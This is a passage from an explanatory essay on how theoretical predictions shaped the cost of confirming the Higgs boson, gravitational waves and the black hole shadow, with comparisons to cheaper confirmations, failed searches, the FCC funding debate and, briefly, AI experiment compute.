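where M is the Higgs boson's mass and G_F, the Fermi constant, measures the strength of the weak force (about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ when masses are in GeV). Unitarity requires a to be at most 1, which gives the limit

M ≤ √(8π√2 / 3G_F) ≈ 1,000 GeV, or 1 TeV.

A stricter condition, *a* ≤ 1/2, lowers the limit to about 710 GeV, so the exact number depends on how cautious one wants to be. For the boson that the LHC found, *a* is only about 0.015. According to *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions*, Mary Gaillard, who had co-written the 1975 survey of how the boson might appear in experiments, later developed the argument extensively with Michael Chanowitz.

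The limit holds only if the usual method of calculation works. A heavier Higgs boson would have meant that this method fails and that W and Z bosons interact strongly at energies around 1 TeV, an effect that experiments could also detect. It would not have contradicted quantum mechanics. According to *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* (2009), "a Higgs boson, strong scattering, or other new physics" had to appear at energies not much above 1 TeV. *Lee-Quigg-Thacker Bounds for Higgs Boson Masses in a Two-Doublet Model* applies the argument to a rival theory with five Higgs bosons and concludes that at least one should be lighter than 580 GeV.

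The upper limit on the Higgs boson's mass made a large collider a much safer investment, because physicists could design one from which they would learn something important even if the boson did not exist. Without the limit, each search that found nothing would only have been a reason to build a bigger machine, with no obvious point at which to stop.

Measurements then narrowed the range from both ends. Shortly before the LHC ran, precise measurements of other particles pointed to a Higgs mass of no more than about 200 GeV, according to *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong* (2016). This upper limit assumes the standard theory is right, while the lower limits come mostly from direct searches.

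| Period | Lower end (GeV) | Upper end (GeV) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 0.02 | about 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Late 1990s | about 82 | about 1,000 | 12 |
| Just before the LHC ran | 114.4 | about 200 | 1.7 |
| Early 2012 | 116 | 127 | 1.1 |

*The Top Quark and Higgs Boson at Hadron Colliders* gives 82 GeV as the mass up to which LEP was then sensitive. Much of the narrowing came too late to save money on the LHC. CERN approved the collider in 1994, so the limit of about 1 TeV had to guide its design, and measurements from the following decade could not make the machine smaller.

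Stronger theoretical assumptions gave a narrower but incorrect range. *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* puts the mass between 134 and 180 GeV if the theory holds without any additions up to very high energies. The boson's mass is 125 GeV, so a machine designed to search only the predicted range might have missed it.

A correct prediction of the mass could have saved far more. LEP would have made Higgs bosons together with Z bosons, so it needed at least 125 + 91 = 216 GeV to make a 125 GeV Higgs, about 5 per cent more than it reached. Electrons in a ring lose energy in proportion to the fourth power of their energy, so LEP would have had to replace about 20 per cent more energy on each turn. It would also have had to run somewhat above the minimum to make enough bosons, and it is unclear what such an upgrade would have cost. But physicists who knew the mass could have considered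 improving LEP before building a new collider to find the boson.

Theory let astronomers calculate the size of a black hole's shadow from its mass and distance, so they didn't have to survey many objects to find ones worth observing. A black hole of ten solar masses 3,000 light-years away would have a shadow about 0.001 microarcseconds wide, roughly 40,000 times too small for the EHT. Doeleman told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the project had two primary targets, M87 and Sagittarius A*, because it could resolve the event horizon of both.

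### How much observing time do templates save?

Theory can also save money after the instrument exists, by making better use of its data. For gravitational waves, the expected number of detections is

N = ⟨VT⟩ × R,

where R is the number of mergers per unit of volume and time, and ⟨VT⟩ is the volume of space a search covers multiplied by its observing time. *GWTC-3* (2021), a catalogue of detections, uses this formula to compare search programs. If templates let a search see g times as far, they multiply the volume by g³. A search without them has to run g³ times as long to find as many mergers.

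If g = 1.3, then g³ is about 2.2, so one year of observing with templates is equivalent to 2.2 years without them. At LIGO's operating cost of about $48 million a year, the extra 1.2 years would cost about $57 million. The rule holds only for fairly nearby sources, because the expansion of the universe weakens it at great distances.

The measured gain from templates can be smaller. In *Sensitivity Comparison of Searches for Binary Black Hole Coalescences* (2014), Mohapatra, Cadonati and colleagues added about 25,000 simulated signals to data that the original LIGO detectors recorded in 2007, then ran three search programs on the combined data. For pairs of black holes with a combined mass of 25 to 100 Suns, the search with templates of the whole merger found half the signals at a distance of 94 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years), and the search without templates did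 so at 84. The gain was smaller still at the distance where each program found 90 per cent of the signals.

| Gain in distance, g | Gain in volume, g³ | Extra operating cost of matching one year without templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (measured, 90 per cent of signals) | 1.2 | $11 million |
| 1.12 (measured, half of signals) | 1.4 | $19 million |
| 1.3 (worked example) | 2.2 | $57 million |

The third program used templates for only the last part of the signal, when the newly merged black hole rings like a bell. It reached 75 megaparsecs, less than the program with no templates. In this test, a partial theory gave a shorter reach than no theory because the search left out the rest of the signal.

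These gains are useful but small compared with those from better hardware. The Advanced LIGO upgrade, which cost about $245 million, multiplied the volume of space the detectors could search by at least 27 in their most sensitive frequency band, more than any improvement in templates could have.

LIGO's first two confirmed detections show when templates matter. The first, GW150914, was loud and short, while the second, which arrived on 26 December 2015, was weaker and longer.

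| | GW150914 | GW151226 |
|---|---|---|
| Masses of the black holes (Suns) | 36 and 29 | 14 and 7.5 |
| Peak strain | 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Length of the visible signal | 0.2 seconds | about 1 second |
| Wave cycles in that time | about 8 | about 55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 24 | 13 |
| First found by | search without templates, within 3 minutes | search with templates, within 70 seconds |
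| Significance without templates | 4.6 sigma | not detected |

The fast versions of the template searches missed GW150914. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* describes this as unsurprising, since the detectors had been on for only two days. Because the signal was so strong, a slower template analysis later raised the significance only from 4.6 to 5.1 sigma.

Even the search without templates relied on some theory. It reached 4.6 sigma by comparing GW150914 only with noise events whose frequency rose over time, as theory predicts for a merger. Abbott's paper on GW150914 reports that without this restriction, four noise events in 67,400 years of artificial data were louder than the signal, and the significance fell to 4.4 sigma.

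GW151226 was too faint to see in the raw data. Its peak was below the detector noise, and its energy was spread over many more cycles than GW150914's. About half of its signal-to-noise ratio came from the first 45 cycles, which were weaker than the last ten. *GW151226* (Abbott, 2016) calls matched filtering "essential" to the detection and reports that the searches that first found GW150914 did not detect this signal. A search without templates has to add up all the power in the region where a signal might be, including the noise, so a longer signal brings in more noise. For short signals confined to a narrow range of frequencies, such searches can come close to the sensitivity of matched filtering (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*).

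Searches with templates can even be less sensitive than searches without them for very heavy black holes, whose signals last only a few cycles in the detectors' range and can look like bursts of noise. *Sensitivity of gravitational wave searches to the full signal* (2017) found that a search without templates could be 5.5 times as sensitive at large masses, even when the templates closely matched the signals. The template search did better at higher false alarm rates. LIGO and its partners therefore run several search programs side by side. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the paper behind the latest catalogue, finds that different programs do best for different masses and also reports their combined sensitivity.

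Templates raised the number of confident detections in the first observing run from one to two, though they did not make the first detection happen sooner. They matter even more for neutron stars, which are lighter and so produce longer signals.

### What better theory could not reduce

Matched filtering with the right template is the best way to find a signal of known shape in steady, random noise. Once physicists know the exact waveform, they can't get more from the data by refining their theory of it. They can only reduce the noise, wait for a closer merger or observe for longer.

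LIGO's detections of GW150914 and GW151226 depended on upgraded hardware. The upgraded detectors were at least three times as sensitive as the originals. Even with perfect templates, the original detectors would have recorded a signal-to-noise ratio of at most about 8 for GW150914 and about 4 for GW151226. In the 2015 data, noise alone could produce a candidate with a ratio of 9.6 about once in 2.3 years, so neither signal would have stood out.

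The number of collisions needed set a minimum cost for confirming the Higgs boson. ATLAS expected 4.9 sigma from its 10.6 inverse femtobarns of data. Even if physicists had known the mass exactly, an expected five sigma would have required about 11 inverse femtobarns, enough to produce some 220,000 Higgs bosons. Physicists knew from theory which decays to look for, but theory could not make those decays more common or remove the background.

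Physicists could have required less evidence because the theory was already so successful. A three-sigma result takes only 36 per cent as much data as a five-sigma one, or about 4 inverse femtobarns for ATLAS. The experiment had collected 4.8 by the end of 2011, when both it and CMS had an excess of about three sigma near 125 GeV. Accepting that excess as a discovery would have saved only about half a year of running, after decades of preparation. It would also have meant relying on the theory to help confirm itself.

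The EHT had a different minimum requirement. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, telescopes a few hundred kilometres apart could not resolve a ring 40 microarcseconds wide, and no calculation could change that. The astronomers needed dishes on several continents, with enough sensitivity to combine their signals. Assumptions about what images should look like helped fill the gaps between telescopes but could not replace the longest distances between them.

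### What became cheaper during the wait

Theory let physicists postpone the cost of experiments because they could use a prediction before anyone had confirmed it. CERN dates the Standard Model, the theory of particles that includes the Higgs mechanism, to the early 1970s. Physicists worked with it for about forty years before finding the Higgs boson. Astronomers likewise used general relativity to interpret observations of pairs of neutron stars long before LIGO detected a gravitational wave.

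The delay saved money only where somebody else developed or paid for the technology in the meantime.

| Project | Developed or paid for elsewhere | Paid for by the project |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | LEP's tunnel, general advances in computing | Superconducting magnets, cooling system, detectors |
| Gravitational waves | The basic laser, computers fast enough to simulate mergers | Vacuum tubes, mirrors, suspensions, a very stable laser |
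| Black hole shadow | Eight observatories, atomic clocks, disks, satellite navigation | Fast recorders, the system that combined ALMA's dishes, imaging software |

The laser shows how unpredictable such help can be. Nobody could have built LIGO in 1916, because lasers did not exist until 1960. Córdova told the House committee that NSF had given Charles Townes, a pioneer of the maser and the laser, 17 grants over his lifetime, and that he did not foresee uses such as eye surgery. Masers, which amplify microwaves as lasers amplify light, now keep time for the EHT. Most of this work was done for other purposes, so neither LIGO nor the EHT had to pay for it.

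Superconducting magnets were an established technology by the 1990s, but the Large Hadron Collider needed stronger ones than an ordinary accelerator used. CERN describes them as one of the project's most formidable technological challenges. Waiting had made the magnets possible, but CERN still had to design, test and buy them.

The EHT benefited most from waiting, because faster electronics let astronomers use smaller dishes and therefore, as Doeleman told the committee, less steel.

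Bandwidth increased eightfold between 2007 and 2017, so two dishes about 7 metres across could produce as strong a signal as two 12-metre dishes did before. If one of the pair is already very large, as ALMA is, the other could shrink from 12 metres to about 4. The savings are limited because each site still needs a receiver, an atomic clock, a building, power and people, whatever the size of its dish.

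Lonsdale told the committee that gathering enough signal to image a black hole had only recently become technically possible, because sites such as ALMA had more dish area and telescopes could record many frequencies at once. By 2019, each site was recording onto 128 disks in parallel, which he compared to downloading 11,000 high-definition films at the same time. The EHT paid for its recorders, but the computer industry had developed the disks for other customers.

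Waiting also costs money. NSF funded gravitational-wave research for about 40 years before the first detection, and some of that money kept a skilled community together while the detectors found nothing. The agency might have spent less in total if the first interferometers had been as sensitive as the later ones, but it could not have built the later ones without experience from the first.

### Why the spending came in a few large projects

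In these experiments, a somewhat weaker instrument can find far less, or nothing at all. LEP fell about 5 per cent short of the energy it needed and found no Higgs boson. A gravitational-wave detector with half the sensitivity has to run eight times as long to find as many mergers. It therefore makes sense to put the money into one very good instrument, which needs a large team. ATLAS and CMS together had about 6,000 people, and LIGO had more than 1,000.

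Relying on a single instrument also concentrates risk. ATLAS and CMS could check each other's results, but both depended on the same accelerator. When an electrical connection failed nine days after the LHC started, neither experiment recorded a collision for another 14 months. At the round number of $100,000 a person used above, their scientists' pay for that period would come to about $700 million. This is not the cost of the fault, because much of that time went on useful preparation, but it shows how many people one machine could delay.

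LIGO needed both of its detectors, since a signal in only one could have been noise. No other detector could have substituted for either in September 2015, because Virgo in Italy was being upgraded, and GEO 600 in Germany was not in observing mode and could not have detected GW150914 anyway. LIGO's two detectors ran together for 18.4 of the 38.6 days in the first analysis, so a merger arriving at a random moment in that period had about a 48% chance of arriving while both were working.

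A strong scientific case does not ensure that a government will finish paying for an experiment. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, before it had produced any collisions. The argument of Lee, Quigg and Thacker that a large enough collider would very likely find something applied to it just as it did to the LHC. Accounts of the cancellation usually put the money already spent at about $2 billion, which would be nearly twice what NSF had spent on LIGO by 2016 and more than 30 times the whole budget of the EHT project.

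After the cancellation, the search depended mainly on the LHC. If CERN had also abandoned the LHC, the best evidence would probably have come from the Tevatron, whose excess at 125 GeV reached only about three sigma. The Tevatron would have needed about three times as much data to reach five sigma.

The EHT took smaller risks. NSF's programme for new astronomical technology gave it eight separate awards in its early years, and the experiments of 2007, 2009 and 2012 each tested whether the next step was worth funding. Doeleman recalled that at the start the team did not know whether the centre of M87 or of our galaxy contained anything small enough to be worth observing. As the evidence grew, other countries also invested. If the project had failed, the observatories would still have had plenty of other work. The EHT could proceed in stages because it could add existing telescopes one at a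 time, each improving the result, whereas most of a collider is of little use until the ring is complete.

### Would anyone have searched without the theory?

One objection is that the comparison is meaningless because nobody would have built these machines without the theory. A search without theory would have cost nothing and had no chance of a discovery. On this view, theory caused the spending and saved no money.

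This is mostly right about LIGO. NSF built its detectors, with arms 4 kilometres long, mainly to find the gravitational waves that general relativity predicts. Without that prediction, it is hard to imagine anyone paying $1.1 billion to measure such tiny changes in length. The fair comparison for LIGO is between the same detectors with and without templates, as in the calculations above.

The objection is weaker for the Higgs boson. Physicists had other reasons to build a more powerful collider, and a particle that decays into two photons can show up as a bump even if nobody expects it. Without theory, though, they would have had to search in many more places. A 6.5 sigma bump would still count as five sigma after a correction for about 7,000 places, enough to cover about 70 kinds of particle pair if each needed a correction as large as the factor of about 100 that ATLAS used. In photon pairs,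 ATLAS had a 4.5 sigma excess, but the signal was 1.8 times as strong as predicted, so a signal of the predicted strength would have given about 2.5 sigma. Raising that to 6.5 would take nearly seven times the data, or roughly 70 inverse femtobarns. ATLAS recorded more than four times that amount between 2015 and 2024.

So the same collider would probably have found the boson without a prediction, but several years later. This assumes the trigger would still have kept the photon pairs, which seems likely because energetic photons are interesting for many other reasons. Physicists might also have taken much longer to work out what the new particle was.

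The black hole image falls between these cases. The telescopes already existed, NSF had supported the technique for linking them since the late 1960s, and astronomers had other reasons to study the centre of M87, which has a powerful jet. They might eventually have found a dark patch inside a bright ring by accident. But without the theory, they would have had no particular reason to observe at a wavelength as short as 1.3 millimetres, and no way to calculate the black hole's mass from the ring's width.

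The objection therefore limits claims about savings on construction, where theory often created the demand for the instrument. It does not undermine the savings in data and observing time, which one can estimate for an existing instrument. In the table, "removed" refers to those savings and to searches that theory made unnecessary.

| Case | Removed | Postponed | Concentrated | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
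| Higgs boson | Partly. The 1 TeV limit gave the search an end point, and predicted decays saved years of data, but the unknown mass kept the machine large. | Partly. CERN reused a tunnel but paid for new magnets and detectors. | Strongly. Two experiments depended on one accelerator. | Concentrated |
| Gravitational waves | Slightly. Templates cut observing time by about 30 per cent in one test and were essential for GW151226, but did not reduce the cost of construction. | Strongly. The project had to wait for lasers, fast computers and decades of detector development. | Strongly. Two detectors had to work at the same time. | Postponed, then concentrated |
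| Black hole shadow | Partly. The predicted size identified two suitable targets and the resolution needed. | Strongly. Other budgets paid for the telescopes, and better electronics reduced the dish area needed. | Weakly. Small awards paid for a series of tests on existing telescopes. | Postponed, and largely paid for by others |

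## Do cheaper confirmations and failed predictions show the same pattern?

Cheaper confirmations mostly show the same pattern, but failed predictions do not. Physicists could test some predictions cheaply because the effect was large or because someone had already paid for the instrument. Existing instruments are also why the black hole image cost its own project so little. Experimenters can spend decades looking for something that theory suggests and never find it, and looking only at successful predictions leaves out that expense. The Higgs boson, gravitational waves and the black hole shadow are a biased sample because all three searches were expensive and all three succeeded.

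### The 1919 eclipse

General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. For a ray that just grazes the Sun, the angle is

θ = 4GM / (c²R),

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. A calculation in which light has weight but space is not curved gives half as much, 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers then called the Newtonian value. To measure the bending, they photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse, photographed the same stars at night some months earlier or later, and compared the positions.

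Britain sent one team to Sobral in Brazil and another to the island of Principe, off West Africa, for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. The organising committee applied for £1,100 for travel and equipment, according to the University of St Andrews' *The Controversial British-led Eclipse Expeditions of 1919 That Verified General Relativity*. Massive Science puts that at roughly £61,400 in today's money, which is less than the round figure of $100,000 used above for one scientist's annual pay. The grant did not have to cover the astronomers' salaries, and the teams borrowed two of the three main lenses from Oxford and the Royal Irish Academy.

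The test was cheap mainly because the effect was large by the standards of the time. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal who organised the expeditions, pointed out in 1921 that the shifts were ten times as large as those astronomers already measured to find the distances to stars.

| Telescope | Usable plates | Bending at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Distance from Einstein's value | Distance from the Newtonian value |
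|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 sigma | 6.2 sigma |
| Principe, wide-field lens | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| Sobral, wide-field lens | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52 (rejected) | not calculated | not calculated |

The team rejected the largest set of plates because the telescope had gone out of focus during the eclipse and blurred the stars. It was back in focus that evening. The plates gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, assuming the fault had changed the scale of the picture, or 1.52 assuming it had only distorted the images.

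In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the rejected plates were as good as the ones from Principe, and that Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe team and strongly favoured Einstein's theory, had let his bias decide the result. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, repeated the calculations and found that Earman and Glymour had mistaken the spread among the individual plates, 0.48 arcseconds, for the full uncertainty of their average. This left out the systematic error that was the reason for rejecting the plates. Every standard way of combining all three sets gives a value slightly above Einstein's prediction.

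Eddington did not make the decision either. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, shows that Dyson's group at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates separately, and *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) describes Dyson as sceptical of the theory. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson published the star measurements from all three telescopes in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, so anyone could check them. Astronomers remeasured the Sobral plates in 1979 with modern equipment and got 1.87 ± 0.13 arcseconds.

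The low price depended partly on luck. Astronomers had prepared for eclipses in 1912, 1914 and 1918 without publishing a result, and the outbreak of war in 1914 stranded Greenwich's instruments in Russia. In 1919 the Sun happened to lie in front of a bright star cluster, the Hyades, yet cloud still spoiled most of the Principe plates. The cheap experiment was precise enough to distinguish a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds from one of 1.75, but later eclipse expeditions failed to make the measurement more precise. Radio astronomers eventually did so with better instruments and without eclipses, by tracking distant radio sources as the Sun passed near them, and confirmed the predicted bending to within a few parts in ten thousand.

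### The binary pulsar

The first evidence of gravitational waves came from a pair of neutron stars that cost very little to find. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered the pair in 1974 with the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which had opened 11 years earlier and cost about $9 million. One of the stars is a pulsar, a spinning neutron star whose radio beam sweeps past Earth 17 times a second. It works as a very accurate clock and orbits its companion every 7.75 hours.

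If the pair radiates gravitational waves, it loses energy, the orbit shrinks, and the orbital period P becomes shorter at the rate

Ṗ = −(192π/5) × [2πGℳ / (c³P)]^(5/3) × f(e).

Here ℳ is the chirp mass, the same combination of masses that LIGO measures, and e describes how elongated the orbit is. The factor

f(e) = (1 + 73e²/24 + 37e⁴/96) / (1 − e²)^(7/2)

is 1 for a circle. For this pair e is 0.617 and f is about 12, because the stars radiate most strongly when they swing close together. With masses of 1.44 and 1.39 Suns, which Taylor's group worked out from other effects in the timing of the pulses, the period should shorten by 2.4 × 10⁻¹² seconds every second, or 76 millionths of a second a year.

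That would be hard to measure directly in a single orbit, but the effect accumulates. Each orbit finishes slightly earlier than the one before, so the total shift grows with the square of the time t:

Δt = ½ (Ṗ/P) t².

The stars are ahead of schedule by about 0.04 seconds after one year, 0.7 seconds after four and 39 seconds after thirty. The astronomers only had to observe the pulsar from time to time, which left the telescope free for other work. The test was cheap because it was indirect, the telescope already existed, and the signal grew over time.

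LIGO added a test in much stronger gravity. The neutron stars move at around a thousandth of the speed of light, while the black holes of GW150914 reached about half the speed of light just before they merged. LIGO also found heavy pairs of black holes, which Arecibo could never have seen because they emit no radio pulses. But the pulsar made LIGO a safer investment by showing that gravitational waves carry away energy as predicted and that some pairs of neutron stars will eventually merge.

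### The W and Z particles

The W and Z bosons show how much a predicted mass can save. In the simplest version of the calculation, their masses are

M_W = √(πα / (√2 G_F)) / sin θ and M_Z = M_W / cos θ,

where α, about 1/137, is the strength of electromagnetism, G_F is the Fermi constant and θ is an angle that describes how the two forces mix. Experiments with neutrino beams in the 1970s put sin²θ at roughly 0.23. The formulas then give 78 GeV for the W and 89 GeV for the Z, and quantum corrections raise both by about 3 per cent.

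CERN therefore knew roughly how much energy it needed, which it never knew for the Higgs boson. Its Super Proton Synchrotron, a ring 7 kilometres around that started up in 1976, fired protons at stationary targets. Most of the energy in such a collision carries the debris forward, so a 400 GeV proton hitting one at rest leaves only about √(2 × 400 × 0.94) ≈ 27 GeV for making new particles. Carlo Rubbia and his colleagues proposed sending antiprotons round the same ring in the opposite direction. Antiprotons have the opposite charge, so the existing magnets could steer both beams, and two beams of 270 GeV would collide with a total energy of 540 GeV.

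The difficulty was collecting enough antiprotons in a narrow beam, which Simon van der Meer solved with stochastic cooling. CERN had to pay for an antiproton source and two large detectors, but not for a new ring. The experiments announced the W in January 1983 and the Z a few months later, each from a handful of events. In the United States, Brookhaven National Laboratory had begun building a new collider, ISABELLE, partly to find the same particles. The government cancelled it in 1983 after spending more than $200 million.

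Physicists had already accepted much of the theory on indirect evidence. In 1973 a CERN experiment had seen neutrinos scatter in a way that required something like the Z, and the theory's creators received the Nobel Prize in 1979, before anyone had produced the W or the Z. Detecting the particles directly let physicists measure their masses and compare them with the formulas above. LEP later made about 17 million Z bosons, and precise measurements of those helped narrow the range of possible masses for the Higgs boson.

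### Predictions that experiments have not confirmed

Experimenters have also spent decades looking for particles and decays that theorists had good reasons to propose, without finding them.

| Prediction | Published limit | Rough cost of the search | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetric particles | Partners of the gluon heavier than about 2.3 TeV in simple models | Little beyond the LHC itself | The Higgs boson |
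| Proton decay | Lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for the most-studied decay (2020) | About $100 million to build Super-Kamiokande | Neutrinos have mass |
| Weakly interacting dark matter | Cross-section below 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres at 40 GeV (2025) | Tens of millions of dollars for LUX-ZEPLIN | Signs of neutrinos from the Sun |

Supersymmetry would give every known particle a partner, usually a heavier one. Many theorists expected the LHC to find some of these partners, because they would help explain why the Higgs boson is so light compared with the energies at which gravity becomes a strong force. ATLAS and CMS have found none. The mass limits they have set depend on assumptions about how the partners decay, so partners lighter than those limits could still have escaped notice. Partners could also be too heavy for the LHC to produce, and their masses have no upper limit equivalent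 to the Higgs boson's 1 TeV, so there is no clear point at which to end the search.

Proton decay was a more definite prediction. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that unites the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces, and it implied that protons live for about 10³¹ years at most. At that rate, some of the protons in a large tank of water would decay within a year. The central 22,500 tonnes of Super-Kamiokande, a detector under a mountain in Japan, hold about 7.5 × 10³³ protons, so a lifetime of 10³¹ years would mean 750 decays a year. Smaller detectors in Ohio and Japan had already ruled out this version of the theory in the 1980s.

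The limit for a search that finds nothing is

τ > Nε / 2.3,

where N is the number of protons multiplied by the years of observation and ε is the fraction of decays the detector would recognise. The 2.3 comes from the rules of chance, because an experiment that should see 2.3 events on average has a 10 per cent chance of seeing none. Super-Kamiokande's 450,000 tonne-years of data amount to 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. With an efficiency of about 40 per cent this gives 2.6 × 10³⁴ years, close to the published limit. A tenfold improvement takes ten times as much water or time, and other unified theories predict lifetimes beyond the present reach.

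The water tanks turned out to be excellent neutrino detectors. Kamiokande, the predecessor of Super-Kamiokande, detected about a dozen neutrinos from a supernova in 1987. The main discovery came in 1998, when Super-Kamiokande used atmospheric neutrinos, which had been a nuisance in the search for proton decay, to show that neutrinos change type as they travel. They can do this only if they have mass, and the original Standard Model gave them none.

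Astronomers have strong evidence for dark matter because they see its gravity in galaxies and clusters. Theorists proposed that it consists of WIMPs, heavy particles that interact about as weakly as neutrinos do. A WIMP would occasionally hit an atomic nucleus inside a detector, and experiments looking for these collisions have become more than a million times more sensitive since the 1980s. One of them, LUX-ZEPLIN, uses ten tonnes of liquid xenon about a mile underground in South Dakota. Its limit for 40 GeV WIMPs comes from 280 days of data. In December 2025 the LUX-ZEPLIN team reported an analysis of 417 days of data that found no light WIMPs but showed signs of solar neutrinos at 4.5 sigma. Those neutrinos will make further searches harder because they produce the same faint signals.

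### What a success costs when some searches fail

Looking only at successes understates what a confirmation costs. If one search in n succeeds, the average spending for each confirmed prediction is

C + (n − 1)F,

where C is the cost of the successful search and F is the average cost of a failed one. Suppose a successful search costs $1 billion.

| Searches for each success | If each failure costs $100 million | If each failure costs $1 billion |
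|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $1.4 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 | $1.9 billion | $10 billion |

Someone who studied only the successful search would report $1 billion in every row. That error grows with the cost of the failures, and becomes large when they cost as much as successes. The failures described here were closer to the cheap end, since Super-Kamiokande and LUX-ZEPLIN each cost far less than LIGO, and the LHC would have run even if nobody had been looking for supersymmetry. If the eclipse attempts in 1912, 1914 and 1918 had each cost as much as the one in 1919, including them would raise the cost of the success from £1,100 to £4,400, which is still tiny.

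These examples cannot supply the value of n, because they are well-known cases rather than a complete list. They are also hard to count, since supersymmetry could be one failed prediction or hundreds of models. The odds of confirmation also differ between theories. General relativity had explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before 1919, and neutrino experiments supported the theory of the weak force before CERN converted its accelerator. Supersymmetry and unified theories had no comparable experimental support. A funder can therefore judge a theory's odds better by how well it has done in other tests than by guessing an average.

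Failed searches can still lead to other discoveries. Super-Kamiokande's discovery of neutrino mass was more surprising than many confirmations, and a funder who counts it would not regard the experiment as a failure. But it was not the result that theory had predicted, so it is poor evidence that theory saved money on experiments.

### The dispute over a larger collider

CERN now has to decide whether to build a much bigger machine, with no firm prediction that it will find a new particle. The Future Circular Collider would be a ring 90.7 kilometres around, more than three times as long as the LHC's. Its first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, and a proton collider could later reuse the tunnel. Over 15 years FCC-ee should produce about 6 trillion Z bosons and 2.7 million Higgs bosons, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). The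 LHC has already made more Higgs bosons than that, but electron-positron collisions leave much less debris, which allows more precise measurements.

Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain* puts the first stage at 15 billion francs. That is nearly three times what the LHC and its detectors cost, without adjusting for inflation.

The physicists Grigoris Panoutsopoulos and Frank Zimmermann defended the project in 2019 in *Scientific American*'s *Which Should Come First in Physics*. They accept that no theory predicts where new particles lie. They argue that experiment should take the lead because no proposal for going beyond the Standard Model has passed an experimental test. Their examples are the early study of electricity, the discovery of quarks at Stanford in the late 1960s, and Tycho Brahe's precise observations of the planets, which led to Kepler's laws.

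Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist, replied in *Which Should Come First in Physics: Theory or Experiment? Glad You Asked* that physicists had promised the LHC would help answer questions such as what dark matter is, and it has not. In her view, the field is stuck because physicists chose their experiments carelessly, and running more of them will not help. She wants telescopes, satellites, gravitational-wave detectors and precision measurements to come first, and would reconsider a larger collider if it became cheaper or if new evidence made a discovery more likely. In *Really Big Experiments That Physicists Dream Of* (2020), on her blog Backreaction, she adds that physicists who simply want to look for something new can do it with experiments that make more financial sense.

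Hossenfelder is right that the theoretical case for the new collider is weaker than it was for the LHC. Now that physicists have found the Higgs boson, the unitarity argument no longer guarantees anything new within the new collider's reach. The historical examples do not make up for this, because Panoutsopoulos and Zimmermann chose exploratory projects that succeeded, and these reveal little about how often such projects succeed.

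But Hossenfelder gives no estimate of the odds for her alternatives either, and the smaller searches for WIMPs have found nothing new so far. Her proposal is safer mainly because a failure would cost less, and it would mean giving up measurements that only a collider can make. The strongest argument for FCC-ee is that it would measure the Higgs boson much more precisely, whether or not it found a new particle. Hossenfelder dismisses this as adding a digit to some constants, while supporters point out that the Higgs boson is the least understood particle in the theory. LEP's measurements of the Z boson show that such precision can be useful, but they don't show that it is worth 15 billion francs.

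The CERN Council's *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) names a cheaper, reduced FCC-ee as the preferred fallback, with two experiments instead of four, less power and no top-quark run. This would cut the construction cost by about 15 per cent, or a little over 2 billion francs. Another option, LEP3, would reuse the LHC's tunnel and cost much less, but according to the update it would do substantially less precise physics than FCC-ee.

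On 22 May 2026 the Council, which represents CERN's member states, adopted the strategy that recommends FCC-ee. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, reports that the vote was unanimous. The vote did not commit any money, and the resolution leaves construction to a separate decision, which CERN (2026) hopes the Council can make by 2028.

According to Swissinfo, half of the 15 billion francs should come from the member states. CERN hopes for another 3 billion euros from the European Union, private donors have pledged 860 million euros, and 4 billion francs are missing. The hoped-for EU money and the missing 4 billion are together about 45 per cent of the total. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, objects to using the EU's long-term budget in this way. Qazinform's *Over 70 Nobel laureates urge EU to boost research funding* (2026) reports that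 an October proposal cut that budget's research programme for 2028 to 2034 from 175 billion euros to 158 billion, and that EU leaders hope to agree on a figure in December.

CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, is touring European capitals to win support for a new collider, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026). The LHC also met resistance from member states, and Canelli notes that CERN cut about 800 permanent staff to absorb its cost. If the Council approves the new collider, it could start in the late 2040s, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), several years after the LHC's planned shutdown in 2041.

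## Is the computing used in AI research like the cost of these instruments?

Only a small part of the computing used in AI research is comparable to the cost of these instruments. An AI company's largest training runs resemble the physics projects because each is one expensive attempt that the company cannot easily repeat. But most of the research money goes on experiment compute, the computing power a developer uses for research runs rather than for the final training of its released models or for serving users. Research runs can be large or tiny, they use general-purpose chips, and theory rarely predicts their results in detail.

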